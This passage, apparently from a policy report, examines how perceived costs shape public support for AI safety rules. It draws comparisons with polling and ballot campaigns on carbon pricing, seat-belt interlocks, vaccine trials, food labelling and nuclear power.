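Participants read their statement only once, but they had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue, so they paid more attention than most people pay to a politician. A voter, however, may hear the same argument every week for a year. No experiment on AI shows whether repetition strengthens the effect or makes people tire of the argument.

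Small effects are expensive to measure, and this may be part of the reason why nobody has run the missing experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two groups, when a share p supports the policy, a researcher needs roughly

n = 15.7 × p × (1 − p) / d²

people in each group. If support is 64%, as it was in Battiston and colleagues' control group, an effect of 6.7 points requires about 800 people per group, and one of 2.6 points requires about 5,350. An experiment with a control group, an innovation argument and a China argument, each of the last two with and without a rebuttal, has five groups and would need nearly 27,000 people. A pollster who splits an ordinary sample of 1,000 in half would probably find nothing, and might wrongly conclude that the argument doesn't work.

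### When opposition comes before the belief

Even a strong correlation between expecting a capability loss and opposing rules could arise with no effect of the belief on support. Suppose that two people don't mind losing capability at all, so w = 0, and that both have v = 1. Ana expects a testing law to reduce risk by 0.5 and Ben expects it to reduce risk by 0.1, so their support is 0.5 and 0.1. Now suppose that people look more kindly on a law they like, and so expect less damage from it:

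expected capability loss = 0.4 − 0.5 × support

Ana then expects a loss of 0.15 and Ben expects 0.35. A pollster would find that Ben, who is less supportive, expects more than twice the loss. But convincing him that the loss is only 0.15 would not change his support, because he didn't base it on the loss he expected.

The French carbon tax study and the experiments on solution aversion show that people reason this way about climate policy. No experiment has tested whether they do so about AI rules, but some evidence suggests that this can't be the main reason people accept the innovation argument. In the Program for Public Consultation's survey, most people who found that argument convincing still supported government testing, so they can't have accepted the argument as an excuse to oppose testing.

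Among the minority who oppose AI rules, opposition may still produce the belief that rules hurt innovation. People who dislike government in general need a reason to give a pollster, and "it will hurt innovation" is a respectable one. But people seem less defensive about AI than about carbon taxes. Opponents of the French carbon tax dismissed good news about it, whereas pessimists about AI in Battiston and colleagues' experiment moved towards the optimistic statement they read. However, they were judging AI's effect on the economy, and might have been more stubborn about the effect of a law if they had already taken a side on it.

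Attitudes to the industry also don't seem to determine all of people's other views on AI. In the seven countries Lundgren and Tallberg studied, people who trusted technology companies saw less risk in AI (a correlation of −0.37), but trust in the companies was almost unrelated to whether people thought AI required regulation (0.04). If people supported regulation mainly to express dislike of big technology companies, the second correlation should have been clearly negative.

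Researchers could test for the reverse effect, in which disliking a law makes people expect it to delay new models, by changing people's support for the law without changing what it requires. They might tell a random half of the sample that an unpopular company had lobbied for the law, then ask everyone how many months it would delay new models. If the people told about the lobbying expected a longer delay, dislike of the law would have produced that belief. The test would fail if people inferred from the lobbying what the law does, so the researchers would have to spell out its requirements in full.

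### Following a party

Voters may also follow politicians they trust, both in believing that safety rules make AI less capable and in opposing regulation. In that case the argument itself would hardly matter, and hearing it from someone else would not change voters' views.

By the summer of 2025 this had not happened on any large scale. The Program for Public Consultation ran its survey shortly after the White House published a plan opposing AI regulation on the ground that it would keep the United States from dominating the technology. Even so, 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats favoured government tests before use. Many respondents had surely never heard of the plan, and the survey did not include their party's position.

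Lundgren and Tallberg also found that left-wing and right-wing respondents made similar choices between safety and innovation, and Battiston and colleagues found no clear difference by ideology in how people responded to their statements. Both teams collected their data when the parties' views of AI companies were closer together than they were by spring 2026. Their messages also carried no party label, so they couldn't have prompted anyone to follow a party.

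Jacobson and colleagues name several developments that could turn AI into a party issue, including rival definitions of the problem and disagreement over policy tools. The China argument redefines the problem fairly effectively. It changes the question from whether products are safe to whether the country is strong, and Republicans already care more about national strength.

To separate the effect of an argument from the effect of its speaker, an experiment has to vary both. In a US experiment reported in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, Mitts and Raviv (2024) randomised what a message said and who delivered it. Their messages were about racial bias, automation at work and the social effects of language models, so the experiment did not test the claim that rules hold AI back.

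The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* reports how far American voters agreed with quotations from five well-known people. Because each person is quoted making a different argument, the results can't separate the effect of the speaker from the effect of the argument. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo that those who build AI must cultivate moral discernment, and 44% agreed with the Republican senator Josh Hawley that AI works against the working man. Agreement was lowest with the investor Marc Andreessen, a prominent enthusiast for AI. But the pope's statement is much harder to object to than the others, whoever makes it.

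For the competitiveness belief, the simplest version would have four groups, all of which would read a description of a testing law. The first would read nothing else, the second would also read that President Trump opposes the law, the third that it could help China take the lead, and the fourth that Trump opposes it because it could help China take the lead. If Republicans' support fell as much when they read only of Trump's opposition as when they also read his reason, they would be following Trump, and the argument about China would have added nothing.

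## Environmental and climate rules: perceived cost and public support

There is still no good test of how the public responds to the argument that AI safety rules reduce capability, but researchers have studied responses to a similar argument about environmental rules. Opponents of those rules have argued for decades that protecting nature slows the economy. Since 1984, Gallup has asked Americans to choose between protecting the environment, "even at the risk of curbing economic growth", and putting growth first, even if the environment suffers. The question presents the tradeoff as given, like Gallup's question about AI safety rules, so it doesn't show whether people think environmental rules slow growth.

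| Gallup survey | Environment first | Growth first |
|---|---|---|
| March 2005 | 53% | 36% |
| 2010 | 38% | 53% |
| March 2021 | 50% | 42% |
| March 2026 | 58% | 34% |

In most years, more Americans have prioritized the environment than economic growth, except in the hard economic years from 2009 to 2013, according to Gallup's *Americans' Rating of Environment Hits New Low*. Gallup's *Americans Firm in Prioritizing Economy Over Environment* reports that growth led by 15 points in 2010, whereas Gallup had found the environment 17 points ahead five years earlier. Support for prioritizing the environment was back at 50% by 2014, according to NHPR's *Gallup* (2014). Gallup recorded another drop during the pandemic, from 60% in early 2020 to 50% a year later.

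A recession could change answers to Gallup's question in two ways, which the question can't separate. People who have lost work, or fear losing it, may mind a loss of growth more, which is a higher w in the simple model of support. They may also expect environmental rules to do more damage to a weak economy, since the words "at the risk of" don't specify the size of the loss.

The state of the economy is probably the main cause of the declines, though their timing also fits a partisan explanation. A Democratic president took office during each one, Barack Obama in January 2009 and Joe Biden in January 2021, and more people usually tell Gallup that the government is doing too little for the environment when the president is a Republican. But only 49% of Democrats put the environment first in 2010, and the overall figure had recovered by 2014, while Obama was still in office.

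Americans are far more divided by party on the environment than on AI. In 2026, majorities of Democrats and independents prioritized the environment over economic growth, while a majority of Republicans prioritized growth. When Gallup asked about AI, 79% of Republicans chose safety rules over faster development.

Overall demand for government action is about the same on the environment and AI. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 63% said the government did too little to protect the environment, and in the Annenberg survey, 68% said it had regulated AI too little. But the parties are much further apart on the environment, where 91% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans wanted more action, than on AI, where 80% and 58% did. If AI became as partisan as the environment, the national majority for more regulation might hardly shrink, but Republican politicians would have much less reason to vote for it.

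When the research firm GlobeScan let people give growth and the environment equal priority, nearly half of those in 15 large markets did so, three times the share in 2017, according to Trellis' *Growth at any cost is losing its luster*. The increase is uncertain because interviewers asked the 2017 question in person or by telephone, while the latest survey was online, according to GlobeScan's *Public Opinion Is Moving beyond Growth at Any Cost* (2026). Even so, Gallup's question, which offers only two options, probably makes the public look more divided than it is.

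### Fairness and effectiveness

People judge climate policies by more than their cost. Across 89 datasets from 33 countries, covering nearly 120,000 people, perceived fairness and effectiveness were the most important of fifteen factors in support for climate taxes and laws. Knowledge about climate change was only weakly related to support, and age, sex and other demographic traits were almost unrelated to it. Perceived fairness depends partly on cost. For example, a driver who thinks a fuel tax will take more from her than from a richer person who lives near a train station will call the tax unfair.

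Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Fighting Climate Change*, surveyed 40,000 people in 20 countries and found three beliefs that increased support for a climate policy: that it would reduce emissions, that it would not hurt poorer households, and that the respondent's own household would not lose from it.

For their 2022 working paper, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues also asked about each policy's economic impacts. Beliefs about the effect on the economy as a whole are the most similar to the claim that safety rules slow AI, but they are not among the three key beliefs. They may still have some influence, but people seem to care more about their own budgets and those of poorer people than about national output.

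The researchers also tested which information changes support for climate policies. They showed randomly chosen respondents a video about the impacts of climate change in their country, a video about three policies, or both. The policies were a ban on combustion-engine cars, a carbon tax that returns money to households, and a green infrastructure programme. The impacts video did not significantly change support. The policy video, which explained how the policies work and who would gain and lose, raised support for all three and for related policies.

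At least three-quarters of people in every country already agreed that climate change was an important problem, so they may have learned little from a video about its dangers. AI seems different so far, since the pessimistic statement that Battiston and colleagues tested raised demand for intervention. Warnings about AI may lose some of that effect as people get used to them. If so, supporters of a testing law would do better to explain how a test catches a dangerous model.

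The policy video doesn't show how much perceived cost matters, because it covered both effectiveness and fairness. A viewer who learned that a carbon tax would cut emissions and also pay her a rebate had two new reasons to support it. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues cite Swiss and Swedish studies in which people overestimated the costs of carbon pricing and underestimated its benefits, so correcting either mistake might have been enough to raise support.

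In some settings, people also preferred regulations, such as mandatory insulation or a ban on polluting cars in city centres, to taxes meant to change behaviour. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues link this to a preference for policies that seem effective and fair. Regulations may also be more popular because people are rarely billed for them directly. Drivers see a fuel tax whenever they fill the tank, but tenants are unlikely to know how much of their rent pays for insulation. AI safety requirements are also regulations, and most people will never see what they cost.

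### Support at different prices

Gallup's question doesn't specify how much growth would be lost by putting the environment first. The pollster AP-NORC, with funding from an energy institute at the University of Chicago, has asked a more precise question. Each respondent imagines that Congress is about to impose a carbon fee that would raise their household's monthly energy costs by a randomly chosen amount. The table shows the share who supported the law (AP-NORC, 2024).

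| Added monthly cost | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 52% | 38% | 45% |
| $10 | 35% | 31% | 37% |
| $20 | 37% | 29% | 34% |
| $40 | 32% | 27% | 29% |
| $75 | 27% | 22% | 25% |
| $100 | 31% | 21% | 25% |

In 2024, support fell from 45% to 25% as the stated cost rose, while opposition grew from 30% to 51%. This is good evidence that a higher stated cost reduces support. The small reversals in 2021 are probably noise, since only about 230 people saw each price that year.

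Support falls faster at low prices than at high ones. In 2024, raising the price from $1 to $10 reduced support by eight points, and raising it from $10 to $100 reduced it by only 12 more. About a quarter of people supported the law at both $75 and $100. Some of them may care so much about the climate that the price hardly matters, and others may not have taken a hypothetical bill very seriously. EPIC, the institute that funds the surveys, estimates that Americans would pay $36 a month on average. If a quarter would pay at least $100, they account for at least $25 of that average (0.25 × 100). The average is therefore a poor description of public opinion, since fewer than half of people would pay even $1.

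In 2024, 58% of the same respondents supported a carbon tax on companies and 16% opposed it, compared with 45% and 30% for the law that would cost their own household $1 a month. A dollar is too little to explain this gap, so the mention of their own bill may have put people off, though the questions differed in other ways too. Economists would expect companies to pass on much of a carbon tax to customers, but many respondents evidently didn't count that against it. AI polls nearly always describe rules as requirements for companies, which probably increases support in the same way.

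Support fell even more sharply in earlier versions of the question. In November 2018, 57% would vote for a $1 fee on their monthly electricity bill and 28% for a $10 fee, according to The Washington Times (2019). AP-NORC's *Public Opinion on Energy Policy under the Trump Administration* reports that in 2017, 46% of households earning at least $100,000 would pay $20 a month, compared with 20% of those earning under $50,000, but there was no such gap at the other five prices, so it could be a fluke. Telling people how the government would spend the money made only a modest difference in 2021, according to EPIC's *Public Opinion on Climate Change and Policy*.

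AP-NORC has also tested arguments about cost instead of prices. Respondents read about an electric-vehicle tax credit that required an American-made battery. Some then read one argument for or against the requirement, and the rest read none.

| Argument about the requirement | Support, 2023 | Support, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 37% |
| Creates higher-paying American jobs | 43% | 39% |
| Expands the American electric vehicle industry | 43% | 39% |
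| Makes electric vehicles more expensive | 34% | 35% |
| Means fewer people buy electric vehicles | 36% | 33% |

In 2023, support was 14 points lower among people who read that the requirement would make the cars more expensive than among people who read no argument. A year later the difference was two points, which could easily be chance. By then, support had fallen among people who read no argument, perhaps because many had heard about the drawbacks elsewhere. The 2024 question also described new rules against Chinese components. Oddly, even the favourable arguments seem to have lowered support in 2023, perhaps because the words "some argue" made the requirement sound controversial.

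### Two votes in Washington State

Washington State held the country's first two public votes on a carbon price, and voters rejected both. Initiative 732, in 2016, would have taxed carbon dioxide at $15 a ton, rising to $25 after one year and eventually to $100. It would have returned the money by cutting the sales tax by one percentage point, nearly abolishing a tax on manufacturers and paying rebates to low-income workers. Initiative 1631, in 2018, would have charged a fee that also began at $15 a ton and spent the money mostly on clean energy, water and forests.

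The 2016 polls below come from Ballotpedia's *Washington Carbon Emission Tax and Sales Tax Reduction, Initiative 732 (2016)*, and the 2018 poll comes from Crosscut's *Washington voters reject carbon fees for second time* (2018).

| Poll or result | Yes | No | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016: Elway, August | 34% | 37% | 30% |
| 2016: KOMO/Strategies 360, early October | 42% | 37% | 21% |
| 2016: YouGov, mid-October | 51% | 44% | 5% |
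| 2016: Elway, late October | 40% | 32% | 28% |
| **2016: result** | **41%** | **59%** | |
| 2018: Crosscut/Elway, early October | 50% | about 36% | 14% |
| **2018: result** | **43%** | **57%** | |

In 2016 the "yes" side finished almost exactly where Elway's last poll had put it. The "no" side gained 27 points, about as many as were undecided, so nearly all undecided voters appear to have voted against the tax. In 2018 there were too few undecided voters to explain the defeat. Even if all of them had voted no, opposition would have reached only 50%, so some people who supported the fee in early October must have changed their minds or stayed home.

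Opponents focused on cost in both campaigns. In 2016 they warned that petrol prices would rise by 25 cents a gallon, electricity prices by 20% and natural gas prices by 15%. Fortune (2016) reports that the sponsors also expected a $25 tax to add about 25 cents to a gallon, but said that the sales tax cut would make other things cheaper. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether households would get their money back.

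One opponent quoted by Fortune said that higher food prices would make Washington "less competitive", and opponents warned in the official case against the measure that businesses would move jobs and pollution to other states. This is much like the argument that strict AI rules will send development to China. Supporters could point to British Columbia, to the north, whose economy had grown faster than its neighbours' after it introduced a carbon tax in 2008. The head of policy at the province's business council told The New York Times that its members had disliked the tax at first, but many had come to accept it.

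Some of the 2016 opposition came from the left and had little to do with energy prices. The state Democratic Party, the state labour federation and several groups representing poorer communities feared that the measure would leave less money for schools and health care, and they wanted the revenue spent on clean energy and jobs. Many of these groups helped to write the 2018 initiative, which called the charge a fee rather than a tax.

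The new opposition campaign argued that the fee would be expensive, unfair and unlikely to achieve much. These arguments are close to the three beliefs that Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found behind support for climate policies, so concern about cost alone can't explain the campaign's effect. Its website called the measure a $2.3 billion energy tax on consumers. Oil companies paid for most of the campaign, which spent $31.6 million, while supporters spent $16.4 million. Sightline, an environmental research group, says that no initiative in the state had ever succeeded against so much opposition spending. But spending doesn't fully explain the result either, because in 2016 supporters outspent opponents by about two to one and did slightly worse than they did this time.

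*Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?* (Anderson, Marinescu and Shor, 2019) is the most thorough study of the votes. It compared results in 6,038 precincts and measured each precinct's ideology from its votes on 12 other ballot measures, on subjects such as gun control and the minimum wage. Ideology accounted for 91% of the variation in support for the carbon price. Precincts with more car commuters and larger homes were less supportive, which is consistent with voters considering their fuel bills, but these factors explained little of the difference between precincts.

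Yet Anderson and colleagues also conclude that cost was decisive in the average precinct. They estimate that the policies would have cost $266 per person a year, and that voters placed little value on the benefits, including the tax cuts in the 2016 measure. The two findings are compatible because the cost was similar everywhere. Suppose three voters value the benefits of a carbon price at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and each subtracts 0.35 for the cost. Their support is −0.25, −0.05 and +0.15, so the measure loses two to one. All three would vote yes if there were no cost, but the cost explains none of the differences between them because it is the same for each.

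The same could happen with AI. If nearly everyone assumed that safety rules slow AI down by about the same amount, a survey would find almost no correlation between that belief and support for the rules, even if the belief lowered everyone's support.

To find out why polls had been so optimistic, the researchers ran an online survey just before the 2018 vote. After they adjusted the sample to resemble American voters, 67% said they would vote for a measure like Initiative 1631. Respondents in Washington were about 20 points less likely to support it than similar people in other states, although they were no less favourable on 11 other environmental issues. Anderson and colleagues attribute the gap to the two real campaigns. The data are consistent with a gap of anywhere from 10 to 30 points, and it includes every effect of a real vote, such as a preference for the status quo. In the version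 published in 2023, they are more cautious about cost and say that expected energy prices only partly explain the average voter's opposition.

Polls that stated a price came closer to the vote results. A cost of $266 per person a year is about $22 a month for someone living alone and $44 for a couple. In AP-NORC's 2024 survey, among people who took a side, 47% supported a monthly fee of $20 and 39% supported one of $40. Support in Washington's two votes, 41% and 43%, fell between those figures. The match is partly luck, since the survey was national and came years later, but it suggests that much of the gap between polls and votes exists because most polls leave out the price.

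Changing how the government would use the money affected who supported the measure more than it affected total support. From 2016 to 2018, support rose 12.5 points in the most Democratic areas, which cast a tenth of the vote, and fell slightly in conservative areas. Cascade PBS (2018) found the same pattern when it compared counties. In a 2022 draft of the study, Anderson and colleagues predicted that neither measure would pass in any other state.

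### How AI rules differ

A carbon price raises a bill that almost every household pays. In AP-NORC's 2024 survey, 84% of adults lived in a household with a petrol car, so opponents could point to a rise in petrol prices that voters would see on the way to work. Opponents of AI rules have no such figure. A shopper who suspects that a green detergent is weak can test it in the wash, but nobody can try an AI model that a rule has delayed. The price experiments suggest that people react to even a small cost when they know they will pay it. The argument that rules hold back AI might therefore persuade more people if opponents linked it to something personal, such as a job or a medical treatment.

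Hardly anyone wants a higher energy bill, whereas many Americans want AI to slow down. If everyone came to believe that a carbon price would be expensive, it would therefore lose support in almost every group. A testing law might gain more supporters than it lost if everyone came to believe it would slow AI.

AI polls could still overstate how people would vote after a hard-fought campaign. If support for AI rules fell by the 20 points estimated for Washington, the 80% in Gallup's AI survey would become 60%, still a majority. But the 55% who backed shared international standards in the AI Policy Institute's poll would become 35%. The drop may be smaller for a rule that doesn't raise household bills. It may also be larger, because Americans had been hearing about climate change for decades before those votes, and their views on AI are probably easier to change.

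The Washington votes provide little evidence about the competitiveness belief. Opponents warned that businesses would leave the state, but Anderson and colleagues estimated the effect of household energy costs, not of that warning. The vote counts don't distinguish people who rejected the tax because of their petrol bills from those who feared for the local aluminium plant.

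## Cars, medicines, food labels and nuclear power

Washington's carbon votes were about a charge on household bills. AI safety rules are more likely to slow people down or inconvenience them, as some rules for cars and vaccines have. Disputes over food labels and nuclear power also involved money, but they show how public support can change during an opposition campaign or after an accident.

### A car that wouldn't start

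From August 1973, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required an ignition interlock in every new American car of the 1974 model year. The car would start only if the people in front had pulled out or fastened their seat belts. According to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), NHTSA would have preferred airbags or other passive restraints, which protect people without any action on their part. It chose the interlock as a stopgap when passive restraints were clearly going to be late. The agency had funded only one trial, in which about a third of people driving rental cars with belt reminders or interlocks said they would disconnect such a system in their own car.

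The interlock worked at first. Observers in six areas found that 59% of drivers of 1974 cars wore belts, compared with 28% of drivers of 1973 cars, which had only a buzzer and a light. Many owners then disconnected it. In a later survey reported by the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, 29.2% of people driving 1974 models wore belts, compared with 21.1% of those driving 1976 models, so most of the gain had disappeared. The conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly cited a finding that 41% of drivers of 1974 cars had bypassed the interlock, and admitted she was one of them.

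House members received so many angry letters that they voted 339 to 49 to end the requirement, according to Time's *A No to Belts and Bags*. The change became law in October 1974, 14 months after the rule took effect.

Buyers pay for airbags once, as part of the car's price, and rarely have to think about them again. In a 1978 survey, Americans preferred, by two to one, that the government require automatic crash protection rather than use interlocks or fines to force people to buckle up. Airbags still met resistance. Jalopnik's *There Was Once A Time When Consumers Fought To Make Their Cars Less Safe* reports that the act that ended the interlock also gave Congress 60 days to veto any airbag standard. Automatic protection became compulsory only after a government decision in 1984, and manufacturers first complied mainly with belts that closed by themselves, which proved cumbersome. Airbags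 eventually became standard in all new light vehicles.

The contrast suggests that people resist an inconvenience they feel every day more than an expense hidden in a price. But the interlock also forced drivers to buckle up, and some may have minded being forced more than the few seconds it took. Few seem to have doubted that belts work. By 1985, 86% of Americans believed that belts saved lives but only 41% wore them, according to Marist Poll's *Time Machine*, so at least 45% believed this and still didn't wear one.

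People's resistance to compulsion did not last either. The public rejected seat belt laws in the 1978 survey, but by 1992 such laws covered 93% of the population. Car manufacturers lobbied hard for them. They had a motive, because the government might have dropped its requirement for automatic protection if enough states had passed belt laws. Belt use among drivers rose from 11% in 1980 to 49% in 1990.

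An AI filter that interrupts a biologist's harmless work is like the interlock, while a test a developer runs before release is more like an airbag. If drivers' reactions are any guide, the filter will annoy the public more than the test, even if the test costs the developer more. Drivers could disconnect the interlock, but most users can't remove a filter, so they may switch to another product or complain to a politician.

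### Testing vaccines during a pandemic

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally approves a vaccine only after trials show it is safe and effective. In 2020, the harm from waiting for those trials was unusually clear, because COVID-19 was killing people every day. Pollsters asked Americans whether they preferred more testing or a faster vaccine. The results in the table come from Morning Consult's *64% of Voters Say U.S. Should Prioritize Thorough COVID-19 Vaccine Testing* (2020), Research!America's *Please indicate which of the following statements comes closer to your view* and Pew Research Center (2020).

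| Poll, 2020 | Stated drawback of testing | Stated drawback of speed | Testing | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult, July | Delay and continued spread of the virus | Vaccine not fully tested | 64% | 22% |
| Research!America, third quarter | People may wait for a vaccine | There may be risks | 47% | 39% |
| Pew Research Center, September | Unnecessary delays | Safety and effectiveness not fully established | 78% | 20% |

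Pew asked which outcome worried people more, so its 78% is the share more worried that approval would move too fast. Testing led by 58 points in Pew's poll but by only eight in Research!America's. Support for speed was lowest when it meant not knowing whether the vaccine worked, and highest when it meant only that "there may be risks". People evidently valued trials partly for showing whether the vaccine was good.

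Their plans to get vaccinated fit this explanation. Pew found that the share who would definitely or probably take a vaccine fell from 72% in May to 51% in September. Among those who would not, 76% named side effects as a major reason, and 72% wanted to know more about how well a vaccine would work.

Distrust of politicians also made people wary of speed. The Washington Times (2020) reports a September poll in which 62% of Americans worried that political pressure would make the FDA approve a vaccine before ensuring its safety. The share was 85% among Democrats and 35% among Republicans. In Pew's survey that month, 69% of Republicans were more worried about haste than delay. If the two polls are comparable, about half of those Republicans worried about haste for some reason other than political pressure.

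*Factors Associated With US Adults' Likelihood of Accepting COVID-19 Vaccination* (Kreps, Prasad and colleagues, 2020) reports a conjoint experiment in which 1,971 adults chose between imaginary vaccines. Emergency authorisation, which requires less evidence than full approval, made people only three percentage points less likely to choose a vaccine. Raising a vaccine's effectiveness from 50% to 90% made them 16 points more likely to choose it. Every description already included the vaccine's effectiveness and its risk of side effects, so full approval added little information. The small effect of authorisation therefore doesn't mean that people thought testing unimportant.

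Full approval did not persuade many unvaccinated people when it came in August 2021. *Vaccine Uptake in the US After Full Food and Drug Administration Approval* (Bailey and Wilson, 2022) compared vaccinations over the next two and a half weeks with an estimate based on earlier American figures and the trend in Britain. Doses that completed a course were 77% above the estimate, but first doses were 16% below it. Approval may have reassured some people enough to come back for a second dose, and others may have been due for one anyway, if many had received a first dose a few weeks earlier. Either way, people who say they are waiting for more testing won't necessarily act when it is finished.

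People were much keener on speed when volunteers bore the extra risk. For *Broad Cross-National Public Support for Accelerated COVID-19 Vaccine Trial Designs*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2020) surveyed 5,920 people in eight places, including the United States, Britain and South Africa. Among those who compared a standard trial with a challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately expose vaccinated volunteers to the virus, 75% preferred the challenge trial. Among those who compared a standard trial with a faster one that gives the vaccine to more volunteers before the early safety results are in, 63% preferred the faster trial.

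The 75% is less surprising given the published example, in which the challenge trial would produce a vaccine six months sooner, save 1.2 million lives, and result in one fewer volunteer death than the standard trial. Respondents also thought the challenge trial was slightly more scientifically valid, so they didn't think they were accepting a worse test. The 63% is better evidence that people are willing to trade safety for speed, because the faster trial in that comparison involved less safety testing. Preferences were similar whether the time saved was two months or six, which suggests that people don't weigh a delay in proportion to its length.

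People's support for an AI test may likewise depend on whether it informs them about the product they will use. Testing whether a medical chatbot gives correct advice does this. Testing whether a model could help a terrorist make a pathogen protects the public but reveals little about how well the model will do anyone's work. Polls on vaccine testing are therefore a better guide to support for the first kind of test than for the second.

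### The campaign against Proposition 37

In November 2012, Californians voted on Proposition 37, which would have required labels on genetically engineered food sold in shops. A label doesn't change the food, so the cost depended on how companies would respond. Supporters cited a report that assumed companies would just print new labels, raising food costs by $1.37 a year. Opponents cited one that assumed many would switch to ingredients that needed no label, raising costs by up to $400 a year per household, according to IVN's *Proposition 37* (2012).

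The figures below come from Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 37, Mandatory Labeling of Genetically Engineered Food Initiative (2012)*, except those from the second USC/Los Angeles Times poll, which come from the Los Angeles Times' *Prop. 37 is in dead heat amid ad blitz*.

| Poll or result, 2012 | Yes | No | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| USC/Los Angeles Times, September 17–23 | 61% | 25% | 14% |
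| SurveyUSA, October 7–9 | 39% | 30% | 31% |
| California Business Roundtable, October 7–10 | 48.3% | 40.2% | 11.5% |
| USC/Los Angeles Times, October 15–21 | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| California Business Roundtable, October 21–28 | 39.1% | 50.5% | 10.5% |
| **Result, November 6** | **48.6%** | **51.4%** | |

Between the two USC polls, support fell by 17 points and opposition rose by 17. During that month, companies such as Monsanto and Coca-Cola paid for many television advertisements against the measure. Opponents raised $44.4 million in total and supporters $10.6 million.

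The campaign's advertisements warned of higher grocery bills and attacked the measure's exemptions. The Los Angeles Times' *Support for Proposition 37 is slipping, poll finds* gives examples: some soy milk would need a label but cow's milk would not, and dog food would but fresh meat would not. The campaign's spokeswoman said the exemptions were what people didn't like.

To test these arguments, McFadden and Lusk (2013), in *Effects of Cost and Campaign Advertising on Support for California's Proposition 37*, surveyed 1,003 Californians five weeks before the vote. At first, 756 (75%) intended to vote yes. The researchers asked them whether they would still do so if the measure raised food costs by a randomly assigned 5% to 25%. Only 388 said they would. Even at the smallest increases, more than 30% withdrew their support.

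Everyone then watched one of two real advertisements and said again how they would vote. The opponents' advertisement, which was mostly about exemptions, reduced support from 375 to 296 of the 503 people who saw it, a drop of almost 16 percentage points. The supporters' advertisement barely changed support, which went from 381 to 379 of 500.

The second group's answers also bear on the price question. About half of the measure's supporters had just said they would stop supporting it if food prices rose, yet after the advertisement support returned to its original level. Most had probably treated the price rise as hypothetical and set it aside once the question no longer mentioned it. The supporters' advertisement could also have won them back, which the study cannot rule out because it had no group that saw neither advertisement. If the first explanation is right, asking about a cost can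 show that people would mind it without convincing them that it will happen. People did not have to imagine the exemptions, because anyone could check them in the text of the measure.

People also reacted less when somebody else would pay. In the September USC poll, support for the measure was 62% without a statement about its cost to the state government and 56% with one, according to East County Magazine's *Poll Finds Ballot Measure to Require Labeling of Genetically Modified Foods Has Broad Support* (2012). The state expected to spend at most about $1 million a year on enforcement, a trivial sum for California, so a larger cost might have had more effect.

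Some of the decline would probably have happened anyway. Jarvis (2013), in *Where Did They Go*, studied decades of polling on California ballot measures and found that support falls during nearly every campaign. Voters may like an idea but find problems in the text, or decide that no change is the safer choice. But *Financing Direct Democracy*, a study of California measures from 1976 to 2004, found that spending for or against a measure strongly affected the vote.

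Proposition 37 repeatedly polled at around 70%, close to the support many AI rules now have, before losing by less than three points. Its opponents persuaded people largely by attacking how it was written. Opponents of an AI law could do the same if, for instance, it covered large developers but exempted small ones whose models were nearly as capable. Voters might then reject the law even if they still wanted AI companies to test their models and didn't believe that testing makes AI worse.

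### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Over the next four years, the American nuclear industry made about 4,300 safety changes to its plants, according to the Associated Press' *Three Mile Island; is it safe now* (1983). Some critics said the industry had made the easy, cheap changes and avoided the most important ones.

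*Nuclear reactions*, a review of surveys from after the accident, found that trust in the nuclear industry had reached a record low and concluded that significantly weakening federal safety standards would go against public preferences. The industry was pressing for looser rules at the time, and the accident seems to have made the public less receptive to its case. But distrust of an industry is indirect evidence of support for particular rules, and the best-known polls asked about nuclear power itself rather than safety rules.

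In 1976, before the Three Mile Island accident, 48% of Americans favoured building more nuclear plants and 31% opposed it, according to HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reports that opposition rose after the accident but supporters still outnumbered opponents. Six months later, most people still believed that nuclear power could be made safe enough for further use. People whose support depended on that belief had a reason to want strict rules as well as nuclear power.

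According to Bisconti Research's *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, support for building more plants did not drop until three years after the accident. Bisconti, a polling firm with close ties to the industry, attributes the delay to the energy crisis of 1979, when people thought the country needed new power plants. By 1982, the crisis and the need had passed. In the simple model of support, a shortage raises w (how much people mind losing a source of power), and an accident raises the risk they see. The timing fits this account, but three years of news about the accident could also have gradually changed people's minds.

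Later accidents abroad had little immediate effect on American opinion. Bisconti found that confidence in the safety of American plants rose after Chernobyl in 1986. After Fukushima in 2011, Gallup found that most Americans still thought their own plants were safe, and that their views on building more had hardly changed in ten years. Gallup (2019) found that 49% of Americans favoured nuclear energy, 49% opposed it, and only 47% thought the plants were safe. According to World Nuclear News' *US public opinion evenly split on nuclear*, this was the first time in Gallup's ten-year trend that more people called nuclear power unsafe than safe. The change came eight years after Fukushima, so the accident is unlikely to be the main cause.

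Support now appears much higher. Bisconti Research (2026) reports that 77% of Americans favour nuclear energy and 23% oppose it. Gallup and Bisconti use different methods, so the 28-point gap between their figures is not a reliable measure of how much support has changed.

*What Americans Think About Nuclear Power*, an article in the newsletter Bet On It, blames regulation for most of the cost and time of building a reactor. It notes that the first American plant took four years to build and the two newest reactors each took more than ten, while construction costs per kilowatt have risen five- to tenfold since the 1970s. This resembles the argument that safety rules will hold back AI. But rising support for nuclear energy doesn't show that the public accepts the case against nuclear regulation, because someone can want more reactors to lower electricity prices and still want inspectors in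 every one.

### How the disputes compare

| Rule | How people would notice the cost | Who would pay | Had an accident occurred? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat-belt interlock | On every trip | Drivers | Many road deaths, but no single event | Congress banned the requirement |
| Airbags | A higher price for a new car | Car buyers | As above | Standard in new cars, after long delays |
| Vaccine trials | More illness and disruption during the wait | Everyone at risk from the virus | A pandemic, but no vaccine disaster | Emergency use first, full approval in August 2021 |
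| Labels on engineered food | Possibly higher grocery bills | Shoppers and taxpayers | No | Voters narrowly rejected it |
| Nuclear safety rules | Higher electricity bills, with no clear cause | Electricity customers | Yes | Thousands of safety changes |

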